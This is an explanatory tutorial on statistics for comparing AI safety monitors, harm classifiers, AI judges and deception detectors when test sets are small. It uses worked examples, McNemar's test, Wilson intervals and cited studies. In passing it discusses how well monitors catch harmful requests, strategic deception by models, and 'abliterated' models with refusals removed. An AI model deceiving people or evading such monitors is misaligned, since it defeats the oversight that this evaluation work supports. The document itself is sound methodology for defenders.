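# Choosing among AI safety evaluation methods when the test sample is small

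## The problem: several candidates and too few test cases to separate them

AI safety evaluation means testing AI systems for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, as well as testing the tools people use to oversee them. Many of these tools are models themselves. A harm classifier sorts prompts or answers into safe and unsafe. A monitor follows a system in use and raises an alarm when a request or an action looks dangerous. An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's output. A deception detector flags cases in which a model deliberately misleads people. A statistical risk model turns measurable signals into a probability that something will go wrong. All of these tools make mistakes, so evaluators have to find out which one makes the fewest.

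There are usually several evaluation methods to choose from. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen candidates for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks. Some were probes, which are small models that take a large model's internal activations as input. Others were versions of Gemini, Google's language model, prompted to give a verdict. The usual way to choose is to run every candidate on the same labelled test cases and pick the one that makes the fewest mistakes. This works tolerably well with thousands of test cases, but with a hundred, the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes is quite often not the best one.

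### Why labelled cases are scarce

Harmless test cases are easy to get, since ordinary traffic supplies them in bulk, but harmful ones with trustworthy labels are much harder to get. Kramár and colleagues relied on cybersecurity experts to curate and label their short attack prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) observe in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that specialised benchmarks with very good labels often hold only tens to hundreds of examples per task. One of their examples is a set of 510 legal contracts that law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of around $2 million.

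Test sets can be small because suitable examples are scarce, even when money is available. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack the examples they would need to test such a detector. The most important kind of detector would catch strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Labeling a transcript as strategic deception therefore requires a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may do so by reflex, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. A model that lies inside a fictional scenario may simply be playing the role its instructions describe. A team could add a thousand such transcripts to its test set in an afternoon without gaining any more examples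 of strategic deception.

### Five monitors and a hundred transcripts

In this invented example, a team has five monitors, A to E, and 100 transcripts in which an AI agent does something harmful. The team first set each monitor's alarm threshold so that it raised 10 false alarms on 1,000 separate harmless transcripts. The false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags, is therefore 1% for all five on those transcripts. The team now needs to compare their detection rates, the share of harmful cases that each monitor flags. A monitor's loss on a test case, the number that records how badly it did, is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch.

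In the table below, each inner cell counts the transcripts that the monitor in the row caught and the monitor in the column missed.

| Caught by | A missed | B missed | C missed | D missed | E missed | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 9 | 14 | 22 | 88 |
| B | 6 | – | 8 | 13 | 21 | 86 |
| C | 5 | 6 | – | 12 | 20 | 84 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 7 | – | 18 | 79 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | – | 70 |

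A has the higher total, but the inner cells show that A and B disagree on only 14 transcripts, called discordant cases. A alone caught 8 of them and B alone caught 6, which gives A its lead of two. If two of the other 86 transcripts were replaced with ones that only B catches, A and B would tie.

### Sampling error and the words for it

The team wants to know how well a monitor would do on all the harmful transcripts it might encounter, and the 100 transcripts are only a sample of these. The sampling error is the difference between the monitor's score on the sample and its long-run rate. Bad labels and unrepresentative transcripts also make scores wrong, whatever the sample size, and the calculations below don't account for them.

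The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error, defined as the standard deviation of the score over many samples of the same size. For a detection rate p on n test cases, the usual estimate is √(p(1−p)/n). Monitor A has p = 0.88 and n = 100, so its standard error is about 3.2 percentage points, which is more than its lead over B. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, a team needs four times as many cases to halve it. *Safety Game* (2025) studied methods for making language models pick safer answers, and its test sets included one of 221 items and one of 11,435. At an accuracy of 85%, the standard error would be 2.4 points on the smaller set and 0.3 on the larger.

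A confidence interval is a range that a fixed rule computes from the sample. The rule is designed so that, over repeated samples, the range contains the true value a stated share of the time, commonly 95%. The share it actually achieves is its coverage. The textbook rule takes the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives A an interval from 81.6% to 94.4%. This rule relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper) and gives intervals that are somewhat too narrow in small samples, for which better rules exist. The scores of B and C both lie inside A's interval. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that overlapping error bars do not settle whether the best-scoring candidate is really the best. The relevant interval for comparing two monitors is the one for the difference between their scores,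 because the monitors all saw the same transcripts and so share some random error, which cancels in the difference.

A test of a difference starts from a null hypothesis, here the assumption that A and B have the same true detection rate. Under that assumption, each discordant case is equally likely to favour A or B, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as lopsided as the team's. Fourteen fair tosses split 8 to 6 or more unevenly 79% of the time, so p = 0.79 and A's lead over B is unremarkable. For A against E, the split is 22 to 4 and p is about 0.0005. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the two monitors are equally good.

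A team can make two kinds of error. It can claim a difference where there is none (a type I error, or false positive), which the 0.05 threshold is meant to keep rare, or it can miss a real difference (a type II error). Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists, and it is usually too low in small samples. Suppose the table were exactly right about A and B, so that in the long run A alone catches 8% of harmful transcripts and B alone catches 6%. A is then truly better, but in a fresh sample of 100, B would still come out ahead about a quarter of the time, and the two would tie roughly another tenth of the time. The chance of a p-value below 0.05 in A's favour would be less than one in ten.

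The top score becomes even less trustworthy as the number of candidates grows, because one of them will score highest even if they are all equally good. If five monitors each had a true detection rate of 85% and made errors independently, their highest and lowest scores on 100 cases would differ by about 8 points on average. A reader could easily come up with reasons for the ranking, even though it would be due to chance.

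A high p-value does not prove that two candidates are alike. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports 30 pairwise tests between safety classifiers, only one of which failed to reach significance (p = 0.076). The two classifiers in that test made similar total numbers of mistakes, but on the 100 harmless items in the test set, one called every item unsafe while the other passed 58%. They are not interchangeable for anyone who has to deal with the false alarms.

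### Ties in published comparisons

Researchers often get results like this when they compute the interval for a difference. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a multilingual safety benchmark and a new classifier, BabelGuard-7B. It compares BabelGuard-7B with PolyGuard-Qwen, which had the highest average score on existing benchmarks among eleven rival classifiers. The comparison uses F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe items that a classifier flags with the share of flagged items that are unsafe. The intervals come from a paired bootstrap, which draws 10,000 new test sets from the original items, with replacement, and records the difference in F1 between the two classifiers on each.

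| Test set | F1 difference (BabelGuard-7B minus PolyGuard-Qwen) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuardPrompts, queries | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, responses | 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| XSafety | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| RTP-LX, queries | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| MultiJail | 0.07 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| CSRT | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| Nemotron, queries | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| Nemotron, responses | 0.07 | 0.06 to 0.13 |

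BabelGuard-7B wins clearly on four test sets. On the other four the interval includes zero, and Zhao and colleagues claim no significant difference there. The ties do not all have the same cause. XSafety has 28,000 items, and its narrow interval shows that any difference is small. CSRT has 315, and its interval leaves room for a lead of four points or a deficit of two. (The exact limits deserve some caution. For the PolyGuardPrompts responses the observed difference sits at the very top of its own interval, which is odd for a bootstrap.)

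The same thing happens with guardrails, classifiers that approve or block an agent's next action. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested four of them on 324 actions labelled by human annotators. One, built on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was at least 16 percentage points more accurate than each of the others, a gap far larger than the uncertainty. But 324 actions were too few to rank the other three, whose accuracies were about 63%, 60% and 58%. The difference between the first two of these was 3.1 points, give or take 6.2, and the remaining differences were no clearer.

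Comparisons of risk models and AI judges have the same problem. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a probe that predicts where a language model is prone to shortcuts in physics problems. On 135 families of problems, the probe scored 0.033 higher than a much simpler measure based on the model's own uncertainty, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to +0.141, which includes zero. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four AI judges with clinicians on 50 items. The intervals for agreement overlapped so much that the paper does not present the order of the judges as an established ranking.

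Most publications don't give readers enough information to notice a tie. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks, only a small part of them about safety. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, a figure Arawjo cites more broadly as the share that report any statistics. Readers therefore usually cannot tell which reported differences are noise, although *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, points out that the figure does not mean that all of them are.

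### Three different questions

"Which one should we take?" can stand for several questions, and a small sample may answer one of them and leave another open.

Finding the best candidate is the most demanding goal a team can set, because it requires telling the leader apart from its closest rival. Kramár and colleagues had this difficulty with their best probe designs. They trained each design from 100 random starting points, kept the version that did best on validation data, and used resampling to estimate how often one design would beat another. For the leading designs, these estimates were 51% and 48%. They concluded that naming a single best design would take more training runs or a larger evaluation set. Their resampling covered only the randomness in training, so the choice of test prompts adds further uncertainty.

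Or the team may want to know which candidates it can rule out, which is often much easier. In the same study, the leading designs beat the simplest probes in nearly every resample, and among the invented monitors, E trails A by a margin that is unlikely to be due to chance. One procedure for ruling out candidates is the model confidence set, which tests them repeatedly and eliminates the weaker ones until the data can no longer separate those that remain.

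A team has to choose a candidate even when it can't tell which is better, since a system that goes live on Monday needs a monitor by then. The choice can legitimately depend on things other than the score, such as cost, speed or how consistent a method is across training runs. Kramár and colleagues continued with a probe whose test error was 2.64%, although a close variant had reached 2.50%, because the variant's error bars were far larger. The invented team could likewise have good reason to deploy B if it were cheaper to run, even without having shown that B is as good as A.

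## Fix the criterion and the list of candidates before looking at the scores

No monitor is best for every team. One that catches a few more attacks but raises many more false alarms suits a team that fears attacks above all, but it would overwhelm a team with only two people to read the alarms. To call a candidate the best, a team has to choose a loss, which specifies how bad each kind of mistake is. Choosing it before looking at the scores matters when the sample is small, because a team that looks first can usually find some reasonable criterion on which its favourite wins.

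### What the usual criteria reward

The hypothetical team compares detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate. This makes sense when people review the alarms, because they only have time to check a limited number of false ones. The criterion doesn't measure how well a monitor would perform at other thresholds.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC) doesn't require a threshold. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. The AUC is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is also the average detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, and the rates below 1%, where many monitors have to operate, make up a hundredth of that range.

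AUC and the catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate can rank the same two monitors in opposite order. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors on 647 harmful requests, each in three wordings from indirect to blunt. On the indirect versions, a probe that reads the protected model's activations had an AUC of 0.92, against 0.86 for gpt-oss-safeguard, a language model that applies a written policy. But with both thresholds set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chats, the probe caught 45% of the requests and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 59%.

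Karne also argues that a catch only matters if the protected model would have answered the request. On the 340 indirect requests that the model answered, the probe caught 22% and gpt-oss-safeguard 55%, so the gap more than doubled. A criterion therefore includes a choice of test cases as well as a formula. But narrowing the cases also shrinks the sample. The model answered only 12 of the blunt requests, which is far too few for comparing monitors.

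Three more criteria combine misses and false alarms in one number. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that a monitor lets pass. F1 equals 2C/(2C + F + M), where C, F and M are the numbers of catches, false alarms and misses. Expected cost multiplies how often each kind of mistake would happen in use by how much harm it would do, then adds the two results.

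Suppose the team also tried B with a lower alarm threshold. This loosened B catches 92 of the 100 harmful transcripts instead of 86, but raises 40 false alarms on the 1,000 harmless ones instead of 10. The table compares it with A, which catches 88 and raises 10 false alarms. The cost rows assume that one transcript in 1,000 is harmful and give the cost per 100,000 transcripts, measured in false alarms.

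| Criterion | A | Loosened B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.935 | 0.940 | Loosened B |
| F1 with 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases | 0.889 | 0.793 | A |
| F1 with 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases, same error rates | 0.931 | 0.939 | Loosened B |
| Expected cost if a miss costs 100 false alarms | 2,199 | 4,796 | A |
| Expected cost if a miss costs 1,000 false alarms | 12,999 | 11,996 | Loosened B |

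Loosened B scores higher on balanced accuracy because it gains four points of detection and adds only three points of false alarms, and the metric ignores how rare harmful transcripts are in practice. The F1 ranking changes with the share of harmful transcripts in the test set, even though the monitors behave the same. Expected cost weighs misses against false alarms directly. Per 100,000 transcripts, loosened B catches 4 more harmful ones and raises 2,997 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 750 times as bad as a false alarm. A team that can't give an exact ratio can often still say whether it is above or below 750.

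Kramár and colleagues used a criterion of this kind, a weighted average of error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. On this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 2.04% against 2.21%. With a weight of 1 for missed attacks, Pro won on the same verdicts, with 0.94% against 1.32%.

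The Brier score directly measures the error in a risk model's predicted probabilities. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the bad outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A prediction of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if the outcome happened and 0.64 if it did not. Halving all of a model's predictions leaves its AUC unchanged, because the cases stay in the same order, but it worsens the Brier score if the predictions were accurate. A low Brier score means little by itself when the outcome is rare. If 1% of cases go wrong, a model that predicts 1% every time scores 0.0099.

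Detection rate, Brier score and expected cost are also more practical criteria in a small sample because they are averages over test cases (weighted ones, for expected cost), so a team can compute a loss for each case and compare two candidates case by case. F1 and AUC aren't simple averages. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for metrics like F1, and the bootstrap is the other common option.

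### A threshold has sampling error too

The five monitors each raised 10 false alarms on 1,000 harmless transcripts, and it is tempting to say that they all operate at 1%. But 10 in 1,000 is only an estimate. The textbook interval around it runs from 0.4% to 1.6%. One of the better rules that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

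Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 10 alarms in 1,000 cases, the formula gives a range of 0.5% to 1.8%. The sample is effectively small because only ten of the thousand cases set off an alarm.

So A may really flag 1.5% of harmless transcripts while B flags 0.7%. A looser threshold also catches more harmful transcripts, so some of A's two-transcript lead could come from a lucky draw of harmless transcripts.

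A standard way to keep a false alarm rate below a cap is to pick the threshold by rank. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) presents this method and shows by simulation that the more obvious one, matching the observed rate to the cap, fails to keep the true rate below the cap. If a team lets a monitor flag the r highest-scoring of n harmless cases, the probability that the true rate exceeds the cap α is at most the probability of r or fewer successes in n independent trials with success probability α. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains that this bound depends only on the rank, the cap and the sample size, whatever kind of model produces the scores.

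With 1,000 harmless cases and a 1% cap on the false alarm rate, a monitor that flags 10 of those cases has up to a 58% chance of a true rate above the cap. The chance reaches 58% if the threshold equals the eleventh-highest score. To bring it below 5%, the team can let the monitor flag at most 4 cases. With fewer than 299 harmless cases, no threshold keeps the chance below 5%. *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019) gives this minimum as log δ / log(1−α), where α is the cap and δ is the accepted probability of exceeding it. *HNPclassifier* (2026), an R package, extends the method to several ordered classes, such as grades of severity.

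The stricter rule protects the reviewers' time, but it doesn't make the monitors comparable. Four false alarms in 1,000 are compatible with true rates from about 0.2% to 1.0%, a wider range in relative terms than before.

To carry the uncertainty into the comparison, the team can bootstrap the whole procedure, including the step that sets the thresholds:

1. Draw 1,000 harmless transcripts with replacement, the same ones for every monitor.
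2. Reset each monitor's threshold so that it flags 10 of them.
3. Draw 100 harmful transcripts with replacement, again the same for all, and record the difference in detection rate between A and B at the new thresholds.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

This requires the team to save the monitors' raw scores, not only their verdicts. The interval is also rough because about ten transcripts determine each threshold. It compares how well the monitors perform when a team calibrates them this way.

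The alternative is to treat each monitor, with the threshold it would use in deployment, as one fixed candidate. The harmless transcripts then no longer affect the interval for the detection rates, but a team has to report the uncertainty in the false alarm rates alongside that interval. The invented team does this.

More harmless cases help either way, and they are easy to collect. With 100 false alarms in 10,000 cases, the Wilson interval narrows to 0.8%–1.2%. But a larger sample won't help if it comes from the wrong source. One way to check the source is to set the thresholds again on harmless cases from a second one. Karne did this with another collection of chats, and the results held.

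### What to write down in advance

In medicine and psychology, researchers often pre-register a study by depositing a dated plan of the analysis before they carry it out. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, adapted this to predictive models. Before training, researchers record the question, the data, the metric with any threshold, and the baselines. Before testing, they record the final model, any changes to the plan, and whether they have already looked at the test data.

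One example is a study that predicts how often people will repost a message. A model that predicted whether a message would reach ten reposts was right almost 100% of the time, because few messages get that far. When the task was to predict the number of reposts, a model explained about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first result as a success and leave out the second.

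For a comparison of monitors, the plan can be short. The invented team writes down four things:

- The candidates are monitors A to E, each with one prompt, one model version and one threshold, set on the 1,000 harmless transcripts.
- The main criterion is the detection rate on the 100 harmful transcripts.
- The smallest difference that would matter is 5 percentage points.
- The error level is 5%, for the whole set of comparisons together.

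The third entry takes the most thought, and the team can't get it from the scores. The team expects around 200 harmful transcripts a year and would accept a slower or more expensive monitor if it caught ten more of them, a difference of 5 percentage points. With more at stake per transcript, 2 points might be enough. Differences detected in a large sample may be too small to act on, and a small sample may fail to rule out differences that would matter a great deal. If the team doesn't fix a figure beforehand, it can call A's two-point lead decisive if it likes A or negligible if it likes B.

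The list of candidates has to include everything the team tried on the test cases. A different prompt makes a new candidate, as does a different threshold, so loosened B would have been the sixth. Suppose each of the five monitors were really the best of ten prompts that its developer had tried on the same 100 transcripts. There would then be 50 candidates and 1,225 pairs, while a reader would see five candidates and ten pairs. A correction for the number of comparisons works from that count, so a correction for ten would be far too weak, and the reader would have no way to fix it. The scores would be inflated as well. If ten prompts all had a true detection rate of 85% and made errors independently, the best of them would score about 90% on average. (Prompts for the same model tend to miss the same cases, which makes the real inflation smaller.)

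Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, documented this on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. In their simulation, submitting the best of ten variants added about 100 points to a model's score. Their first recommendation is to publish every score, with no option to withdraw one. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as they disclose.

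Variants that a team compares only on data outside the test set don't add to the number of candidates. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design 100 times and used validation data to choose among the runs, so each design counts as one candidate. The run with the best test score was often much better than the one they chose. If they had chosen by test score, they would have reported that inflated score, and all 100 runs would have counted as candidates.

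A plan can change for good reasons, but having one makes the change visible. Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, found that this led to extremely high miss rates, and raised it to 5. They disclosed the change and published the results under both weightings, so readers can see that the order of Flash and Pro depends on the weight.

It is less clear how much pre-registration improves results in practice. Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use their template and had to remind several to commit to a choice. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three of the six described steps that involved going back to the test data. The exercise had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the students would have done worse without the template.

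### When there are no trustworthy labels

You can only calculate a detection rate if you know which transcripts are harmful. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) consider a Norwegian public agency that has to choose between language models without a suitable Norwegian safety benchmark. In their tool, SimpleAudit, one language model (the auditor) plays a user and probes the candidate model. Another (the judge) grades each conversation from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. SimpleAudit rescales the average grade to give a safety score out of 100. The researchers had no labels to check the score against, so they ran three tests of whether it behaves like a measurement.

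They first compared groups they knew to be different: ordinary models and "abliterated" copies, which have similar abilities but no longer refuse harmful requests. Across three model sizes and the more reliable auditors and judges, the scores separated the two groups with an AUC between 0.89 and 1.00. Each group had only ten runs, and the interval for the lowest AUC extends down to 0.71. The result shows that the score responds to missing refusals, but the comparison doesn't test other failures, such as politely giving dangerous medical advice.

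Gautam and colleagues next tested whether the scores reflect the candidate or the apparatus. They varied the candidate, the auditor and the judge and calculated a partial η² for each, which is the variation that a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. The values were 0.52 for the candidate, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge, and need not add up to 1. The candidate had the largest influence, but including abliterated models makes large differences between candidates easy to find. Among ordinary models alone, the values were closer together, at 0.86, 0.73 and 0.69. Changing the auditor or judge can therefore move the scores considerably, and Gautam and colleagues treat any such change as creating a new instrument that needs testing again.

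They also measured stability across reruns. For ordinary models, the score from a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on average, and the score from nine runs differed by 0.9. They conclude that ten runs are enough. The 0.9 figure supports this less than it seems to, because the nine runs are among the same ten. If single runs scatter independently and differ from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, subsets of nine will necessarily differ from it by about 0.9. The same scatter implies a standard error of roughly 3.5 points for the ten-run average itself. Those figures are for single scenarios, and averaging over a set of scenarios reduces the noise. But reruns repeat the same scenarios, so they can't show how the scores would change with different ones.

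A score can pass one of these tests and fail another. Gautam and colleagues applied the tests to Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, which scores conversations on 38 dimensions. The score for "concerning" behaviour passed all three. The score for unprompted bizarre behaviour depended mostly on the candidate, but did not separate ordinary from abliterated models at two of the three sizes. The score for admirable behaviour depended on the judge at least as much as on the candidate.

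Passing all three is evidence that a difference in scores comes largely from the models. Whether it is a difference in the kind of safety that matters to a Norwegian agency depends on the scenarios, and people who know the field have to assess that. If they can also label some of the conversations by hand, the team can check the judge against those labels and perhaps use it to label more conversations.

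Which of two models looks better can depend on the criterion. In a comparison on 36 Norwegian scenarios, the largest version of Borealis scored 6.0 points higher than Google's Gemma 3 of the same size and had fewer of the most severe failures overall, but more of them on the scenarios about language. The choice of auditor can also determine whether a difference appears at all. When Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5 as the auditor, it probed so hard that the scores of the ordinary models fell within a narrow band. Anyone free to pick the auditor after seeing the scores could make an unwelcome gap disappear, so the auditor, the judge and the scenarios belong in the written plan along with the candidates.

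## Compare two candidates on the same test cases

The usual interval for a single score can be unreliable in small samples, and the same faults affect comparisons of two scores. For monitor A, the textbook rule (the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) gave a reasonable-looking interval of 81.6% to 94.4%. But if A had caught all 100 transcripts, the standard error √(p(1−p)/n) would be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%, as if the team could be certain that A never misses. With 97, 98 or 99 catches, the upper limit would be above 100%.

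Both faults appeared when Bowyer and colleagues computed textbook intervals for several language models on a 20-question benchmark, in which the models spell out strings with 26 tools, one for each letter. Some intervals had no width, and others extended beyond the possible range. With 20 questions, anywhere from 17 to 19 correct answers pushes the upper limit above 100%.

### Better intervals for one score

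The textbook rule calculates the standard error from the observed rate, as if that were the true rate. The Wilson interval instead contains every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that possible true rate. If A's true rate were 80.2%, the standard error would be 4.0 points, and the observed 88% would be 1.96 standard errors above the true rate. If the true rate were 93.0%, the standard error would be only 2.6 points, and 88% would be 1.96 standard errors below it. A's Wilson interval therefore runs from 80.2% to 93.0%. It extends further below 88% than above it because observed rates vary less from sample to sample when the true rate is near 100%.

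A Bayesian interval gives almost the same range by a different method. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the team believed about the rate before the test. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after 88 catches and 12 misses the updated distribution is Beta(1 + 88, 1 + 12). Its middle 95%, called a credible interval, runs from about 80% to 93%. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval, which is what many people wrongly take a confidence interval to mean.

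The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method, guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. For A it gives 80.0% to 93.6%. Bowyer and colleagues advise against it because it is usually wider than necessary.

When a monitor makes no mistakes at all, there is a shortcut called the rule of three: with zero failures in n cases, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of seeing no failures is (1−q)ⁿ. This equals 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. A monitor that catches all 100 transcripts could thus still miss 3% of harmful transcripts in the long run. The same goes for false alarms. Zero in 100 harmless cases is compatible with 30 per 1,000, which could be more than the reviewers can handle, and a team needs about 300 clean cases to claim a rate below 1%. (The Wilson interval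 for 100 out of 100 allows up to 3.7% misses. It is a two-sided interval, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side.)

### How often the intervals contain the truth

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests by drawing 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generating 200 data sets for each accuracy at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases). They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 cases, textbook intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with smaller samples they contained it even less often. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely. The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to their nominal coverage at every sample size.

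The design somewhat favours the Beta interval because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees the right average coverage. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Beta intervals tended to be too wide, but this problem faded quickly as the samples grew.

Arawjo ran a second set of simulations to choose the default methods for evalstats, a Python package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations for a single pass rate used twelve fixed true rates from 2% to 98%, many near 0% or 100%. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

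| Interval | 15 cases | 30 cases | 50 cases | 100 cases | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap (percentile) | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Beta posterior | 96.7% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 90.8% |

The textbook rule does worst at extreme rates. If a monitor's true detection rate is 98%, it will catch all of 15 transcripts 74% of the time, and each of those samples gives a zero-width interval that misses the true rate. The bootstrap has the same problem, since resampling from 15 catches always gives 15 catches. On samples from real benchmark results, the textbook rule did better, with 84.9% coverage at 15 cases and 94.9% at 100. Using it is therefore a small mistake for a middling score on 100 cases but a serious one for a good monitor on 20. The Wilson interval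 requires nothing extra in either situation.

### The standard error of a paired difference

Monitor A caught 88 transcripts and monitor D caught 79. Both were tested on the same transcripts, so the standard error formula for separate samples doesn't apply to the difference between them. An analyst who knew only the totals would use that formula, combining the two standard errors, 3.2 and 4.1 points, as √(3.2² + 4.1²) to get 5.2 points. The resulting interval, 9 ± 10.2, includes zero.

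Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the differences case by case instead. For each transcript, let d be D's loss minus A's loss. It is 1 if only A caught the transcript, −1 if only D did, and 0 if they agreed. The average of d is the difference in detection rates, and its standard error follows from the ordinary formula for an average. With b transcripts that only A caught and c that only D caught, the average of d is (b − c)/n. The average of d² is (b + c)/n, because d² is 1 on every discordant case and 0 elsewhere. The variance of d is the average of d² minus the square of the average of d, so

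SE = √( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n )

For A and D, b is 14, c is 5 and n is 100. The variance is 0.19 − 0.0081 = 0.1819, and the standard error is 4.3 points. The interval is now 9 ± 8.4 points, or 0.6 to 17.4, which excludes zero.

Pairing improves precision because some transcripts are easy or hard for both monitors. A and D caught 74 of the same transcripts, compared with about 69.5 (88% of 79) if their catches were unrelated. The variance of a difference is Var(A) + Var(D) − 2 Cov(A, D), and the covariance is positive when two monitors tend to succeed on the same cases. Here the correlation is 0.34, and pairing removes a third of the variance. To get the same precision from separate samples, the team would have needed about 149 harmful transcripts for each monitor.

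When the two variances are equal, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a share equal to the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller gives a reduction of a third for this case, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. The correlation can also be negative, for instance if a probe and a text-based monitor miss different attacks. The paired standard error is then larger than the unpaired one, but it is still the correct one to use.

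None of this can be done from totals alone. If a team wants others to be able to check its comparison, it has to publish each monitor's verdict on every case, or at least a table of discordant counts like the one for the five monitors.

### McNemar's test and its two versions

The coin-toss calculation that gave p = 0.79 for A against B is the exact version of McNemar's test, the significance test for paired yes-or-no results. A and D disagree on 19 transcripts, and D alone caught 5 of them. The probability of 5 or fewer heads in 19 fair tosses is 3.2%, and doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.064.

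The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result. The probability of exactly 5 heads is 2.2%, so each tail shrinks by 1.1 percentage points and p drops to 0.041. The same data are therefore significant at the 0.05 level under the mid-p version of the test but not under the other version.

The two versions give different results because 19 coin tosses can only split in a few ways, so neither version can have a false positive rate of exactly 5%. The exact test rejects the null hypothesis at a split of 15 to 4 or more uneven. Such splits happen by chance 1.9% of the time, so that is the test's real false positive rate with 19 discordant cases, well under the 5% limit. The mid-p version also rejects at 14 to 5, which raises its false positive rate to 6.4%. With 5 or fewer discordant cases, the exact test can't reach significance, even if all of them favour the same monitor.

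Arawjo compared the exact test with its mid-p version at sample sizes up to 100. On synthetic data with no true difference, the exact test gave a false positive in 1.0% of runs on average and the mid-p version in 1.9%. When there was a small to moderate difference, the exact test found it 28.4% of the time and the mid-p version 33.2%. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version, in line with earlier statistical guidance on paired yes-or-no data. However, the mid-p version's false positive rate reached 8.7% in the worst setting, which used real benchmark data. Part of the excess over 5% is noise, because the simulation ran each setting only 300 times. The exact test's true false positive rate can't exceed 5%, but its worst recorded rate on the same data was 6.3%.

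Either version of the test is defensible if the team names it beforehand. The invented team's plan should have specified the test as well as the error level. A team that computes both versions and reports the one it prefers has in effect chosen the result. Treating 0.064 and 0.041 as very different findings would also be odd, since they summarise the same 14 and 5 transcripts.

### An interval for the difference

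A p-value doesn't show how large the difference might be, so the team also needs an interval. Like the textbook interval for one score, the paired formula above can give a standard error of zero, which happens when two monitors agree on every transcript. The Bonett-Price interval avoids this by adding one imaginary discordant case in each direction. It replaces b with b + 1, c with c + 1 and n with n + 2, and applies the same formula. If two monitors agreed on all 100 transcripts, the interval would be ±2.7 points.

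The table gives the results for A against each of the other monitors.

| Comparison | Discordant cases (for and against A) | Difference in points | Bonett-Price 95% interval | Exact p | Mid-p |
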